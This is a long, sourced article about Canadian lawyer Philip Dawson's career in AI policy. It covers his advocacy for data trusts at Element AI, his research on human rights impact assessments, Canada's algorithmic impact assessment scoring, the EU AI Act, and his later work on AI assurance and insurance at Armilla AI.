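# Philip Dawson's career in AI policy, from Element AI to Armilla AI

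## Legal training, early posts and the path into AI policy

Philip Dawson is a Canadian lawyer and public policy adviser who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. He led public policy at Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI software for other businesses, and began a human rights fellowship at Harvard while there. He later worked as an independent consultant, then became head of AI policy at Armilla AI, a Canadian company that tests AI systems and insures against their failures.

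Dawson's career is interesting mostly because he has dealt with AI risk first for a supplier, Element AI, and later for Armilla, a business whose insurers pay when a supplier's product goes wrong. Besides insurance, Armilla sells AI assurance, which means testing, auditing or certifying an AI system to give others grounds to rely on it.

Most of the biographical facts come from short profiles on the websites of organisations that Dawson has advised, written for or spoken to. Organisations often get this kind of text from the person it describes, and the wording suggests that happened here. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has a speaker profile titled *Phil Dawson* that describes Armilla in exactly the same words as *Phil Dawson* by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. When two such profiles agree on a job title, they were probably copied from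 one source. A slide deck, two versions of a research paper and an interview are better evidence because they date from the time of each post.

### Education and early posts

Dawson holds degrees in political science, comparative politics and law from McGill University in Montreal and the London School of Economics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Philip Dawson*. The Forum does not specify which university awarded each degree, or when. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Philip Dawson* confirms the two universities and calls Dawson a lawyer. None of the profiles mentions a bar admission, so it is unclear whether he ever practised.

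According to the same magazine, Dawson has held senior posts at a United Nations agency, in a government and at an AI software company, evidently Element AI. No public profile names the UN agency or the government body, or gives dates for either post. Both may have come before Element AI, but the only evidence for this is the order of the magazine's list.

### Element AI

The earliest dated record of Dawson's work in AI policy is *Responsible Innovation*, the slides for a talk on 8 July 2020, which list him as Element AI's public policy lead. The World Economic Forum and *Philip Dawson* by Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, both list him in the same post and describe the work as data and AI governance. His start date is not public.

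According to Dawson's slides, Element AI was founded on 25 October 2016. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor known for work on deep learning, was a co-founder, and JF Gagné was chief executive. The company sold advice on moving AI from the laboratory into production, packaged software for supply chains and financial services, access to its researchers, and custom development from proof of concept to deployment. Dawson put its size at 450 AI practitioners, more than 100 with doctorates, and listed offices in Montreal, Toronto, London, Paris, Seoul and Singapore.

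Those numbers come from marketing material and deserve a little caution. Their slide has a 2019 copyright line, so they may describe the company some months before the talk. Another slide in the deck offers customers access to "200+ AI experts", less than half the headline figure, which suggests that "practitioner" included many people who were not researchers.

ServiceNow, an American maker of business software, announced in November 2020 that it was buying Element AI. The date Dawson left is not public either, so it is unclear whether his departure was related to the sale.

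The rest of the July 2020 talk is a fair sample of what the policy job involved. The Egyptian Center for Economic Studies has the slides on its website, and the subtitle is "Update from Canada", so Dawson was presumably explaining Canadian policy to an audience abroad. He sorted it under three headings:

- Research: public investment in AI researchers, and work on responsible AI at home and internationally.
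- An "enabling policy environment": the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, with its algorithmic impact assessment (a structured review of the harms an automated system may cause and how to reduce them), a planned update of private-sector privacy law, Canada's Digital Charter, and standards for data governance.
- Money and people: the "supercluster" programme, with about C$950 million in funding that the private sector was to match, two further innovation programmes, and a visa route that took highly skilled workers about two weeks.

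Dawson listed rules on automated decisions and privacy among the policies that help innovation, where a company lobbyist might have listed them as costs. Nearly every item on his list is something a government does. The list does not include insurers or corporate buyers who demand evidence before they sign a contract. This focus on governments is to be expected in a talk about national policy, but the list is still a useful baseline for what Dawson said four years later.

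In these years Dawson also worked on data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data for the benefit of named people. He co-chaired a Canadian effort to plan standards for data governance.

### The Harvard fellowship and independent work

The World Economic Forum's profile of Dawson lists two concurrent posts, his job at Element AI and a Technology and Human Rights Fellowship at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. It describes his research topic as the human rights implications of public-sector technology projects. *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2022) gives the fellowship's dates as 2020 to 2021 in its author note.

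Dawson wrote that report with Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. They published an earlier version (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2021) in the Carr Center's discussion paper series on 21 October 2021. Access Now, a digital rights campaign group, commissioned the research and published the longer version a year later.

That commission is one of the few specific facts known about the consulting period. The OECD's *Philip Dawson* describes him as an independent consultant on AI policy who previously worked at Element AI, which puts the consulting after the company job. MIT Sloan Management Review says he independently advised international organisations, research institutes, nonprofits and private companies. The Observer Research Foundation adds governments, standards bodies and "Big Tech". None of the three names a client or a project, so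 the scale of this work is hard to judge. In October 2022 Access Now identified Dawson only by the fellowship, which had ended about a year earlier. That would fit someone working independently, although a commissioned report might leave out an employer for other reasons.

### Armilla AI

Armilla AI evaluates AI systems and sells liability insurance against failures such as algorithmic errors and false output from generative models. It is a coverholder, meaning that insurers at Lloyd's of London authorise it to issue policies on their behalf. *Armilla AI* by Lloyd's dates the company's founding to 2020.

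Dawson was head of AI policy at Armilla AI by June 2024, when the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit with corporate members, published an interview with him in its series *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024). He said his job included working with governments, international organisations and standards bodies, and making sure that Armilla's assessments of clients' systems kept up with new legal requirements. He also had a sales role, leading client development with companies built around AI and with larger enterprises in banking, insurance, telecommunications, customer service and recruitment.

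Dawson's sales role matters for reading everything he has said publicly since, because Armilla sells the independent assessments he argues companies should get for AI products. His arguments may well be right, and someone who spends the week talking to buyers knows things about corporate purchasing that an academic does not, but he is an interested party. The interview was also friendly. It ran under the heading "A Member's Story", and the institute had given Armilla a product award the year before.

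There is no known interview in which Dawson explains why he moved into AI. The Responsible AI Institute came closest when it asked what lesson had shaped his work and why the work was important to him. Dawson answered that incentives such as corporate procurement drive responsible AI "much more than regulation". Buyers were starting to require independent assessments and to check their suppliers for AI risk, so a supplier that could not show good practice would lose business. Insurance cover was becoming a further incentive, because Armilla assesses a company against responsible AI frameworks before deciding whether it is eligible.

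Compared with the 2020 slides, this shifts the emphasis from what governments do to what customers and insurers do. The shift may reflect something Dawson learned, or his employer. His conference talks moved in a similar direction. IAPP lists a 2023 session in Canada on new obligations for AI under privacy reform, and a 2024 session titled "The Future of AI Risk Management: From Assurance to Insurance".

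The profiles differ on where Dawson works now. The World Economic Forum's profile still lists him at Element AI. In January 2026 the OECD still described him as an independent consultant. *Philip Dawson* by Tech Policy Press, an outlet that covers technology and democracy, listed him as head of AI policy at Armilla in April 2026. Most likely nobody updated the first two, since the interview shows him at Armilla well before January 2026 and the OECD's text mentions no job later than Element AI. The latest evidence of the Armilla post is from April 2026, so whether he still holds it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

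### Advisory bodies

Alongside these jobs Dawson has sat on several expert groups, mostly ones that give advice and have no power to make rules.

Dawson has been a member of the United Nations' Expert Group on the Governance of Data and AI, which advises UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab for data, on using data and AI responsibly. He also belongs to two expert groups at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose AI principles many governments have adopted. The Expert Group on AI Incidents works on common ways to define and report cases where AI causes harm. The Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability works on how organisations should manage AI risk and answer for it. The OECD calls him a "ONE AI Observer", after its network of AI experts, while IAPP and the Observer Research Foundation call him an active member of that network, though the difference may be purely formal.

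Several profiles of Dawson also list membership of World Economic Forum expert committees, without naming them. The Forum's own profile mentions that he participated in Council of Europe activities but gives no details.

Dawson's best documented membership is on the responsible AI panel that MIT Sloan Management Review runs with the Boston Consulting Group. Panellists respond to a statement by choosing a position from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and explaining their choice. The review has published seven of Dawson's answers, three of which are "neither agree nor disagree".

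Dawson agreed most strongly with the statement that responsible AI belongs on the agenda of top management. He reasoned that companies have to turn legal duties and ethical principles into internal policies, which takes lawyers, ethicists, risk managers and data scientists working together, and often new staff and new testing tools. He argued that only senior management can order that much change, and he expected a patchwork of initiatives, slower delivery and avoidable damage without its leadership. Asked whether companies should tie responsible AI to corporate social responsibility, he stayed neutral and called the link a secondary priority. He said compliance with emerging law and technical standards had to come first, or the social responsibility programme would lack legitimacy.

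Dawson also strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, but his argument here is less convincing. He said "probably the greatest evidence" was the growing market of companies that sell tools for it, such as software for removing personal details from data, testing models and monitoring them in use. That growth is evidence of innovation among the firms that make the tools, but much weaker evidence about the firms that have to buy them, whose AI projects might be faster or slower as a result. Dawson said responsible AI was helping those firms get to market faster, but he gave no figures or cases.

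## Data trusts and data governance at Element AI

Dawson spent much of 2019 promoting data trusts. He gave a talk on them at McGill in March and moderated a panel called *Data Trusts* at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. In November he organised a session in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting. His panellists cancelled in the week before, so he did most of the talking.

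The notice for the March talk, McGill University's *Data trusts* (2019), also includes some details missing from his other profiles. According to the notice, Dawson belongs to the Quebec bar and practised civil and commercial litigation at a national firm. He then worked as a policy adviser at the UN's aviation agency before joining Element AI.

Most of the argument for data trusts is in two texts. Dawson and his colleague Grace Abuhamad wrote the first, *Towards data governance that empowers the public* (2019), a chapter in the yearly survey Global Information Society Watch. The online edition credits only Element AI, but Dawson told the Berlin audience that he and a colleague had written it. The second is *Data Trusts*, a March 2019 white paper by Element AI and the British innovation foundation Nesta. It lists no individual authors, and the only Dawson in its acknowledgements is Alyssa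 Harvey Dawson, general counsel of a company it discusses. Philip Dawson promoted the white paper, but nothing shows that he wrote it.

### Why consent fails

Dawson and Abuhamad opened with Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising in the 2016 American election. The data came from an academic project, and the users never agreed to its use in political advertising. Dawson and Abuhamad saw this as a scandalous example of a common problem, in which companies buy personal data from brokers, profile people online and infer sensitive facts they never disclosed. People who click "I agree" can't realistically know how their data will be used.

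Users also cannot negotiate a company's terms. They accept them or go without the service, and often there is no alternative. Element AI and Nesta cited an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website an average person visits would take 244 hours a year. They added that about 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had policies that required a postgraduate degree to understand. Dawson pointed out in Berlin that the 244-hour estimate dated from 2008 and that the burden had grown since.

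The other complaint was that a few platforms hold most of the data and most of the value that comes from it. The white paper linked this to consent because platforms with so little competition have little reason to offer better terms.

Participants in the workshop behind the white paper mostly rejected data ownership as a solution. Two of them, the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, had argued that ownership suits land much better than data, because nobody can know or control everywhere their data goes. They thought ownership would at most give people something like water rights. Who decides on access and use matters more, and a trust is a way of assigning that decision.

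### How a data trust works

The trustee in a data trust may manage the data itself or rights over it, such as the right to have it erased or moved elsewhere. The white paper's example of an online platform was ride-sharing. For drivers, a trust would work roughly like this:

1. The drivers place their rights over their trip data in the trust. This makes them the settlors, the people who supply the asset.
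2. A charter sets out the trust's purpose and terms. The purpose might be to protect drivers' privacy, or to help the city decide where it needs new bus routes.
3. The charter also identifies the beneficiaries. In the "bottom-up" version that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, these are usually the settlors themselves, so here they would be the drivers.
4. An independent trustee manages the rights under a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest.
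5. The ride-sharing company negotiates with the trustee for access. The trustee could forbid it to collect data from other apps on drivers' phones, or to train self-driving cars on their trips without paying for that use.
6. If a driver claims to have suffered harm, the trustee has to prove that it acted in the beneficiaries' best interests.

That burden of proof is a large part of the appeal, since a driver could hardly find out what had happened to the data. The other part is bargaining power, because a platform can ignore one person who withdraws their data. Dawson suggested in the Internet Governance Forum's *Equitable data governance that empowers the public* (2019), a live transcript of the Berlin session, that a trustee acting for 5, 10 or 50 million people would be harder to ignore.

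It is less clear why a company would agree to deal with the trustee. Ride-sharing firms need a licence to operate, so a city could make negotiating with a trust one of the conditions. Dawson said he found this more feasible than applying trusts to social media, where he could only point to a bill in the US Senate that might create similar intermediaries. The scheme was therefore better suited to businesses that governments already license than to Facebook, the company behind the scandal that opened his chapter. When an audience member asked whether platforms would have to hand over the data they already held, Dawson said he did not know, and that it would take legislation.

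Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to be able to leave one trust for another, which would make trusts compete for members. But the workshop's participants noted that a traditional trust binds the trustee to terms fixed at the start, and that the trustee would have to hold the power to withdraw data. An arrangement that members could keep revising would be more like a company with shareholders. Dawson seemed comfortable with combining the two, and told the Berlin audience that a large trust could borrow its voting rules from corporations.

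Participants also disagreed about the idea of a ride-sharing trust that earned revenue for its members. Some liked it, but others objected strongly because they thought poorer people would sell their data while people who could afford to keep theirs private would do so.

### The Montreal workshop and Sidewalk Labs

These arguments came out of a workshop that Element AI and Nesta held at Element AI's Montreal office on 4 and 5 December 2018. The white paper lists 22 experts in its acknowledgements, including several legal scholars, a trade unionist, and officials from France, the OECD and the Australian Human Rights Commission. Quebec's research funds and the federal innovation ministry were among the sponsors. Participants examined three settings: city data, health data and online platforms.

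The question of who can withdraw data from a trust was hardest for health data. A patient, a hospital and the doctor who took a scan may all have an interest in the image, and it is unclear what a trustee should do if only one of them wants to withdraw it.

The city discussion centred on Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. Sidewalk's general counsel presented the project at the workshop. The company proposed a "civic data trust" to oversee data collected in public spaces. A partner that wanted to install pedestrian counters or adaptive traffic lights would first have to submit an impact assessment to the trustees, who could require the partner to remove identifying details at the point of collection.

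Many participants saw the trust as a warning. Sidewalk had written the terms, so a private company was in effect acting as settlor for data about other people, and residents had no part in the decision. Participants also asked what would happen to someone who walked into the district without knowing about the arrangement. The trust might delete that person's data later, but this would be little help if a company had already trained a model on it.

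Dawson was milder about the plan in Berlin. He praised Sidewalk's data guidelines and impact assessments but said the plan stopped short of using trust law and lacked meaningful consultation. According to Element AI's chapter, Sidewalk's trustees would also have owed no fiduciary duty, which removes most of a trust's value. Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, before its version could be tried, and blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

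Element AI and Nesta concluded that data trusts were "not a panacea" but that governments should help pilot them. They also wanted laws requiring companies to negotiate with trusts in some circumstances and allowing trustees to erase, move or withdraw data on members' behalf.

### Why not make the platforms fiduciaries?

A simpler remedy would put the duty of loyalty on the platforms themselves. The American law professor Jack Balkin proposes treating them as "information fiduciaries". They would owe their users a duty similar to that of a doctor or lawyer, who must use sensitive information in the patient's or client's interest.

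Dawson and Abuhamad's main objection, which they took from Delacroix and Lawrence, is that a platform already owes loyalty to its shareholders. If it earns money by exploiting users' data, it can't faithfully serve both shareholders and users. Delacroix and Lawrence compared such a platform to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs they prescribe.

Balkin responded by proposing to limit the duty by statute and offer platforms immunities or financial incentives for accepting it. Dawson and Abuhamad replied that very little of the duty would remain. Balkin had described the limited duty as a ban on behaving like con men or creating unreasonable risks for users, and they argued that ordinary negligence law already requires companies not to cause harm. They also cited the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who doubted that the proposal was fiduciary in any meaningful sense and thought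 competition law more promising.

This is a strong argument against Balkin because a full duty of loyalty conflicts with the business model, while a weak one adds little to existing law. When someone in Berlin raised banks as a counterexample, Dawson replied that banks owe their clients a duty of care but no positive duty to act in their best interest, which is the duty at issue here.

Still, data trusts may not escape the problem completely. The trustee needs funding, and one of the white paper's suggestions was to charge companies for licences. A trustee funded by licence fees has a reason to approve more licences. The white paper raised the ethical problem of profiting from health data and mentioned state funding as an alternative, but didn't settle the question.

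### Legal obstacles and outside doubts

Dawson and Abuhamad acknowledged that the legal basis for data trusts was unclear, because a trust must hold property and the law does not plainly treat personal data as property. They also noted that it was uncertain whether people could transfer their data rights by contract. A legal paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Data types, data doubts, data trusts* argues that trust law in the United States does not allow general data trusts at all.

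Quebec law might offer a way round this. In the common law tradition, the trustee holds legal title to the asset for someone else's benefit. Under Quebec's Civil Code, neither the settlor, the trustee nor the beneficiary owns the asset, and the trust is a set of rights dedicated to a purpose. Dawson and Abuhamad thought this could make it easier to pool data rights, since nobody would have to decide who owned the data once it was in the trust. However, the Code still requires the settlor to transfer property into the trust at the start, so it still matters whether data counts as property.

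They also listed practical gaps. No profession of data trustees existed, and a single trustee might not cope with the number of decisions, so some researchers had suggested software acting as a "personal AI" trustee. Fiduciary duties also differ between countries, and trusts would need some standard form before they could spread. The white paper also raised the problem of paying damages and suggested that trustees might have to carry liability insurance. Insurance later became central to Dawson's job, but the white paper mentions it only in passing, and he may not have written the paper.

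Some outside critics questioned the purpose of data trusts as well as how they would work. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, noted that developers need large and varied datasets, and argued that letting people withdraw their data could make AI systems more biased. Sean McDonald, who took part in the Montreal workshop, warned in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* that "large, well-financed interests" that wanted to maximise data sharing were shaping the debate.

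McDonald had a point, because people were using "data trust" for two different aims. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted to give individuals more power over companies, while governments mostly wanted more data to flow to AI developers and researchers. In May 2019 the Canadian government suggested that organisations could process de-identified data without consent if a data trust managed it. Dawson and Abuhamad reported this with some interest as a way to spare people endless consent requests, but it would also mean that organisations didn't have to ask them. Element AI had its own interest in access to data, since it built AI products.

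Dawson raised the possibility that data trusts could shelter bad data practices, much as people have used ordinary trusts to shelter money, and he thought regulators would need powers to audit them. He had presented data trusts as a private-law tool that would not need much new legislation. An audience member objected that this approach takes decisions away from elected lawmakers and leaves people to enforce their rights in slow, expensive courts. Dawson agreed that trusts could not replace legislation, and said they might fill gaps in it.

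The early trials gave little support to the legal theory. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three government-funded pilots between December 2018 and March 2019, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, as WILDLABS reported. The institute concluded that the projects did not need trust law but kept the name "data trust". Dawson and Abuhamad criticised that choice in a footnote as likely to confuse people. A year later, the Data Trusts Initiative (2020) still found gaps in understanding of what form data trusts should take and what they should do.

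The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) described Canada's Bill C-11, a federal privacy reform, as a proposal for public data trusts that would reuse de-identified data for "socially beneficial purposes". It listed Element AI among the organizations that had researched the subject. The bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election, and its successor died in January 2025.

A later international study by Aapti, ODI and GPAI, three organisations that work on data and AI policy, examined Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA. Driver's Seat was close to the white paper's example because it let ride-sharing drivers pool their trip data, but it did so as a cooperative rather than a trust. MIDATA is also a cooperative, and Open Humans is a non-profit. It is unclear whether anyone has since built a data trust with the bargaining power Dawson described in Berlin.

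### The 2019 human rights project

Element AI ran a parallel project on human rights. In October 2019 it held a workshop with the Mozilla Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation in Bellagio, Italy, and published a report at the Berlin forum where Dawson spoke. *Taking a Human Rights Approach to AI Governance*, by Rockefeller staff members Tachovsky and Goldman, explained the reasoning. Researchers in Zurich had counted more than 80 sets of AI ethics principles in five years, but many were duplicates and none was a sound basis for regulation. Human rights already had wide acceptance, a legal foundation and established ways to assess and remedy harm.

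The report recommended that governments require human rights impact assessments, reviews against international human rights standards, when they buy AI tools. According to Giving Compass, a service for charitable donors, it wanted to phase in such duties for both the public and private sectors, starting with model frameworks and codes of conduct for each industry. Other recommendations included:

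- an independent national Centre of Expertise on AI, to advise regulators and help with oversight
- public spending on systems whose decisions people can explain
- investors who seek out companies that build AI with respect for rights
- new models of data governance, including data trusts.

The recommendations about public purchasing and investors rely on financial incentives as well as law, an approach Dawson took more forcefully in 2024. Neither summary of the report names him, but he led public policy at the company, so he was probably involved. He soon worked on a similar subject as a Harvard fellow.

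Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dawson wrote an article for Policy Options about governments tracking infections with security cameras, phones and card payments. He contrasted this with "peer-to-peer AI-tracing", a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, Element AI's co-founder. The World Economic Forum also published his article *4 rules to stop governments misusing COVID-19 tech after the crisis*, which addressed the same worry that emergency surveillance would outlast the emergency.

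## Human rights impact assessments and standards for AI

The main product of Dawson's Harvard fellowship was a paper on impact assessments that he wrote with Brandie Nonnecke. Its longer version, *Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022), argued that governments and companies were adopting assessments before anyone had settled how to do them. Nonnecke and Dawson worried that a poor assessment could make things worse by making a dangerous system look safe.

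### Two kinds of assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment usually starts with the AI system. Assessors examine the training data, check the model for bias and ask whether anyone can explain its output. They then look for technical changes that would remove the risks or reduce them to an acceptable level. Some versions also cover health, economic interests or rights. Nonnecke and Dawson noted that the term had no settled definition. They expected technology companies to do most of these assessments themselves, since the companies know their own systems best.

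A human rights impact assessment starts from the people a project could harm. It can cover a single product, but also a company's strategy or its decision to enter a new country. Much of the method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. If a police force wanted to buy facial recognition cameras, for example, the assessors would go through four steps:

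1. They identify the people the system could affect. These include suspects on a watchlist, but also everyone who walks past a camera.
2. They list the relevant rights. Privacy and non-discrimination are the obvious ones, but guidance warns against settling on a short list at the start, and here freedom of assembly matters too.
3. They work out how the project could damage those rights. People who fear misidentification may stay away from a protest. The assessors also consider what legal protections exist and whether the police have a history of abuses.
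4. They look for ways to prevent or reduce the harm, such as a ban on using the cameras at protests. If no safeguard is good enough, the force should drop the project.

An algorithmic assessment of the same cameras might only measure error rates for different groups. Nonnecke and Dawson wanted to combine the two methods, so that technical tests would find the weaknesses and human rights law would help assessors trace how those weaknesses affect people.

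The broader assessment is slow and expensive. Nonnecke and Dawson accepted that extensive fieldwork might suit a smart-city project but would be too much for a small project. They suggested developing "light touch" versions, but did not say what these could safely leave out.

### How an assessment can hide harm

Most guidance reserves algorithmic assessments for "high-risk" systems, so a developer that sets its own risk level has a reason to choose a low one and avoid scrutiny. Without a standard method, it can also choose which harms to look for. If it keeps the results private, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did either.

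The timing of an assessment also matters. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, but only after the violence. Nonnecke and Dawson cited a study by Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, who found that the assessment had missed the most important harms from Facebook's AI tools. Latonero and Agarwal warned that one-off assessments after the fact could become "ethics washing". Companies should instead start assessing a system when they design it and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life.

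Nonnecke and Dawson's example of an early assessment was Sidewalk Labs, the Toronto waterfront project that Dawson had discussed in Berlin. Assessors reviewed more than 50 proposed digital products before the project had approval. The example is awkward because the final report was never published. The evidence that the assessment improved the project's governance is an affidavit from an executive of Waterfront Toronto, the public agency involved, which was then defending a lawsuit over the project.

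### Why human rights law?

Nonnecke and Dawson preferred human rights law to the many sets of AI principles, as Element AI had in its 2019 project. Most of the principles endorsed fairness, transparency and accountability, but these words meant different things in different sets. Treaties, courts and UN bodies have defined the terms of human rights law over decades. A developer who wants to know what "non-discrimination" requires in hiring can look up how courts have applied it.

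Human rights law also turns some design preferences into legal duties. Administrative law generally entitles people to reasons for a government decision against them and a chance to contest it. A public agency that relies on a system nobody can explain may be unable to provide either.

Critics doubt that human rights law can govern AI adequately. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, reviewed their main complaints, which are that the law is weakly enforced, does little about the economic structures behind the harm, and is easy for companies to co-opt. The last complaint is the most relevant to impact assessments, because companies may treat a good score on the required indicators as compliance, without anyone debating whether the system should exist. ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021)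 raised a similar worry about "human rights washing".

Su replied that human rights law still offers definitions of contested terms, a common standard for companies that might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules, and a legal basis for holding those companies to account. Corporate ethics codes offer little of this.

Su's reply is fair where a court or regulator can enforce the duty. It is much weaker when a company voluntarily assesses itself, which is why so much of Nonnecke and Dawson's advice concerns independent checks.

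### Canada's directive

Their worked example of an algorithmic assessment was Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people.

The department fills in a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. In the 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk produce a raw score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, about safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. If the safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of their maximum, the department takes 15 per cent off the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level, from Level I (up to 25 per cent) to Level IV (above 75 per cent).

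A system with a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent, is at Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II.

The level determines the department's duties. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review any system at Level II or above. Requirements for notice, explanations, staff training and human involvement also become stricter as the level rises, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

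Two features of the scoring support Nonnecke and Dawson's concerns about self-assessment. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so on the risk questions, not knowing makes a system look safer. The formula also gives little weight to severity on its own. Questions about the impact on rights, health and livelihoods carry at most 52 points. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would get 31 per cent and count as "moderate impact", though real systems would also score points in other areas.

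Nonnecke and Dawson themselves criticised departments' compliance with the directive. They found that departments had completed and published few assessments since it took effect in 2020, but gave no count. They blamed the difficulty of finding institutional support, money and expertise. Their evidence was a February 2021 newspaper report about the defence department and a search of the government's open data portal that September. They do not seem to have repeated the search for the 2022 version.

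The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later extended the rules to internal uses such as hiring, and required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings, at least in summary, before launch. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes later proposals for a senior official to approve each assessment and for the Secretariat to publish a yearly summary of compliance. In its 2026 guidance, the government tells departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments, so it has probably adopted at least some of these proposals.

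Compliance still looks patchy. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, noted that assessments are meant to be on the open government portal "(and some are)". In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems, announced in the Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register lists more than 400 systems, but many AI tools make no decisions about people and fall outside the directive, so readers can't tell from the total how many assessments are missing. Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment, which would make missing assessments easier to spot.

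### The EU AI Act and Canada's lapsed bill

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by risk and required providers of high-risk systems to show that they complied with the act, though most could assess themselves. *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act* (2021), by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, criticised the draft for not requiring human rights impact assessments.

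Some people proposed filling the gap with the data protection impact assessments that EU privacy law already required. Nonnecke and Dawson thought these were too narrow. The assessments mainly cover systems that use personal data, so they could miss an AI controller in a power grid. They also focus more on individuals than on groups, vary a lot in practice, and don't have to be published.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It meets some of Nonnecke and Dawson's proposals:

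| Proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Make human rights an explicit part of providers' risk management | Providers must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights |
| Require independent assessment in some cases, such as after a serious incident | Most providers still assess themselves, though authorities can investigate and withdraw systems |
| Publish a clear method for assigning risk levels | The Act sets criteria for adding to the high-risk list, but providers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk |
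| Let people who suffer harm trigger investigations | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority |

Unlike the draft, the Act also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They have to describe who the system could affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. These requirements closely follow the four steps of a human rights assessment. The organisations must send the results to a regulator, and public authorities generally have to put a summary in an EU database.

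Many organisations had campaigned for this duty, so it is hard to say whether the paper made any difference. The duty does not cover most private companies that use high-risk AI, including employers. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

Canada tried to regulate private companies too. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the government introduced in June 2022, would have required companies to assess whether their systems were "high-impact" and to reduce the risks of those that were. Companies would have made the initial judgement about risk themselves, the arrangement that worried Nonnecke and Dawson. Their October 2022 report does not discuss the bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

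### Standards and certification

Nonnecke and Dawson hoped technical standards would provide the missing common method. A standard sets out agreed requirements, a conformity assessment checks whether a product or organisation meets them, and a certificate shows customers that it does. Nonnecke and Dawson discussed several standards then in development, including ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

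They objected that engineers and companies dominate many standards committees. The draft AI Act presumed that a system meeting the official European standards complied with the law, so if those standards ignored human rights, a provider could ignore those rights too and still comply. They also warned that certificates can create "false trust". Self-certification involves an obvious conflict of interest, while independent assessment is expensive and qualified assessors are hard to find. Dawson later joined Armilla AI, which sells independent assessments.

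They thought that one scheme, a certification programme from the Responsible AI Institute, "hold[s] promise". The Canada School of Public Service listed Dawson as the institute's senior public policy counsel, and he signed a government-backed report under a similar title in June 2021, four months before the first version of the paper. The 2022 version does not mention this connection. He may have left the institute by then, but readers would have benefited from knowing about the link. The institute was also interviewing a former colleague when it spoke to Dawson in 2024.

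In the paper's final recommendations, Nonnecke and Dawson call for human rights to be an explicit part of AI risk standards and for auditors to have human rights expertise. They also call for a model assessment method that connects a system's technical performance to its effects on vulnerable people. They say governments should help human rights experts take part in standards work, for instance by paying for travel, and should coordinate research spending with pilot schemes for tools that detect bias or monitor systems in use.

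The report's seven recommendations do not include a general duty to carry out human rights assessments, but Access Now called mandatory assessments "vital" when it promoted the report.

### The data governance collaborative

Dawson also worked directly on standards, co-chairing the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative with Anil Arora, Canada's chief statistician. The Standards Council of Canada, the national standards body, convened the collaborative in 2019 after the government launched its Digital Charter. More than 220 people took part, from government, industry, universities, civil society and Indigenous organisations.

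Their task was to find out which data standards existed and which were missing. They settled on 35 issues in January 2020, searched for relevant standards and found about 12,000. The resulting *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, from the Standards Council of Canada, contains one recommendation for each issue. The government launched it on 28 June 2021.

Several of the recommendations reflect Dawson's earlier interests. Recommendation 24 proposes standards for "trusted data intermediaries", including data trusts, and raises the question of when they could make decisions on behalf of the people whose data they hold. Recommendation 34 covers ways to identify and manage bias in AI. Recommendation 35 encourages Canadians to help develop standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

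The recommendations mostly list subjects that need a standard, with little detail on what the standard should require. The six on analytics and AI do not mention human rights, although a few months later Dawson's paper called for AI standards to address them. The roadmap's case for standards was more practical. Canada's provinces have different data rules, and a voluntary standard can work across all of them. Early in the pandemic, for example, health regions had no common codes for protective equipment, so officials could deliver supplies but not specify exactly which type a region needed.

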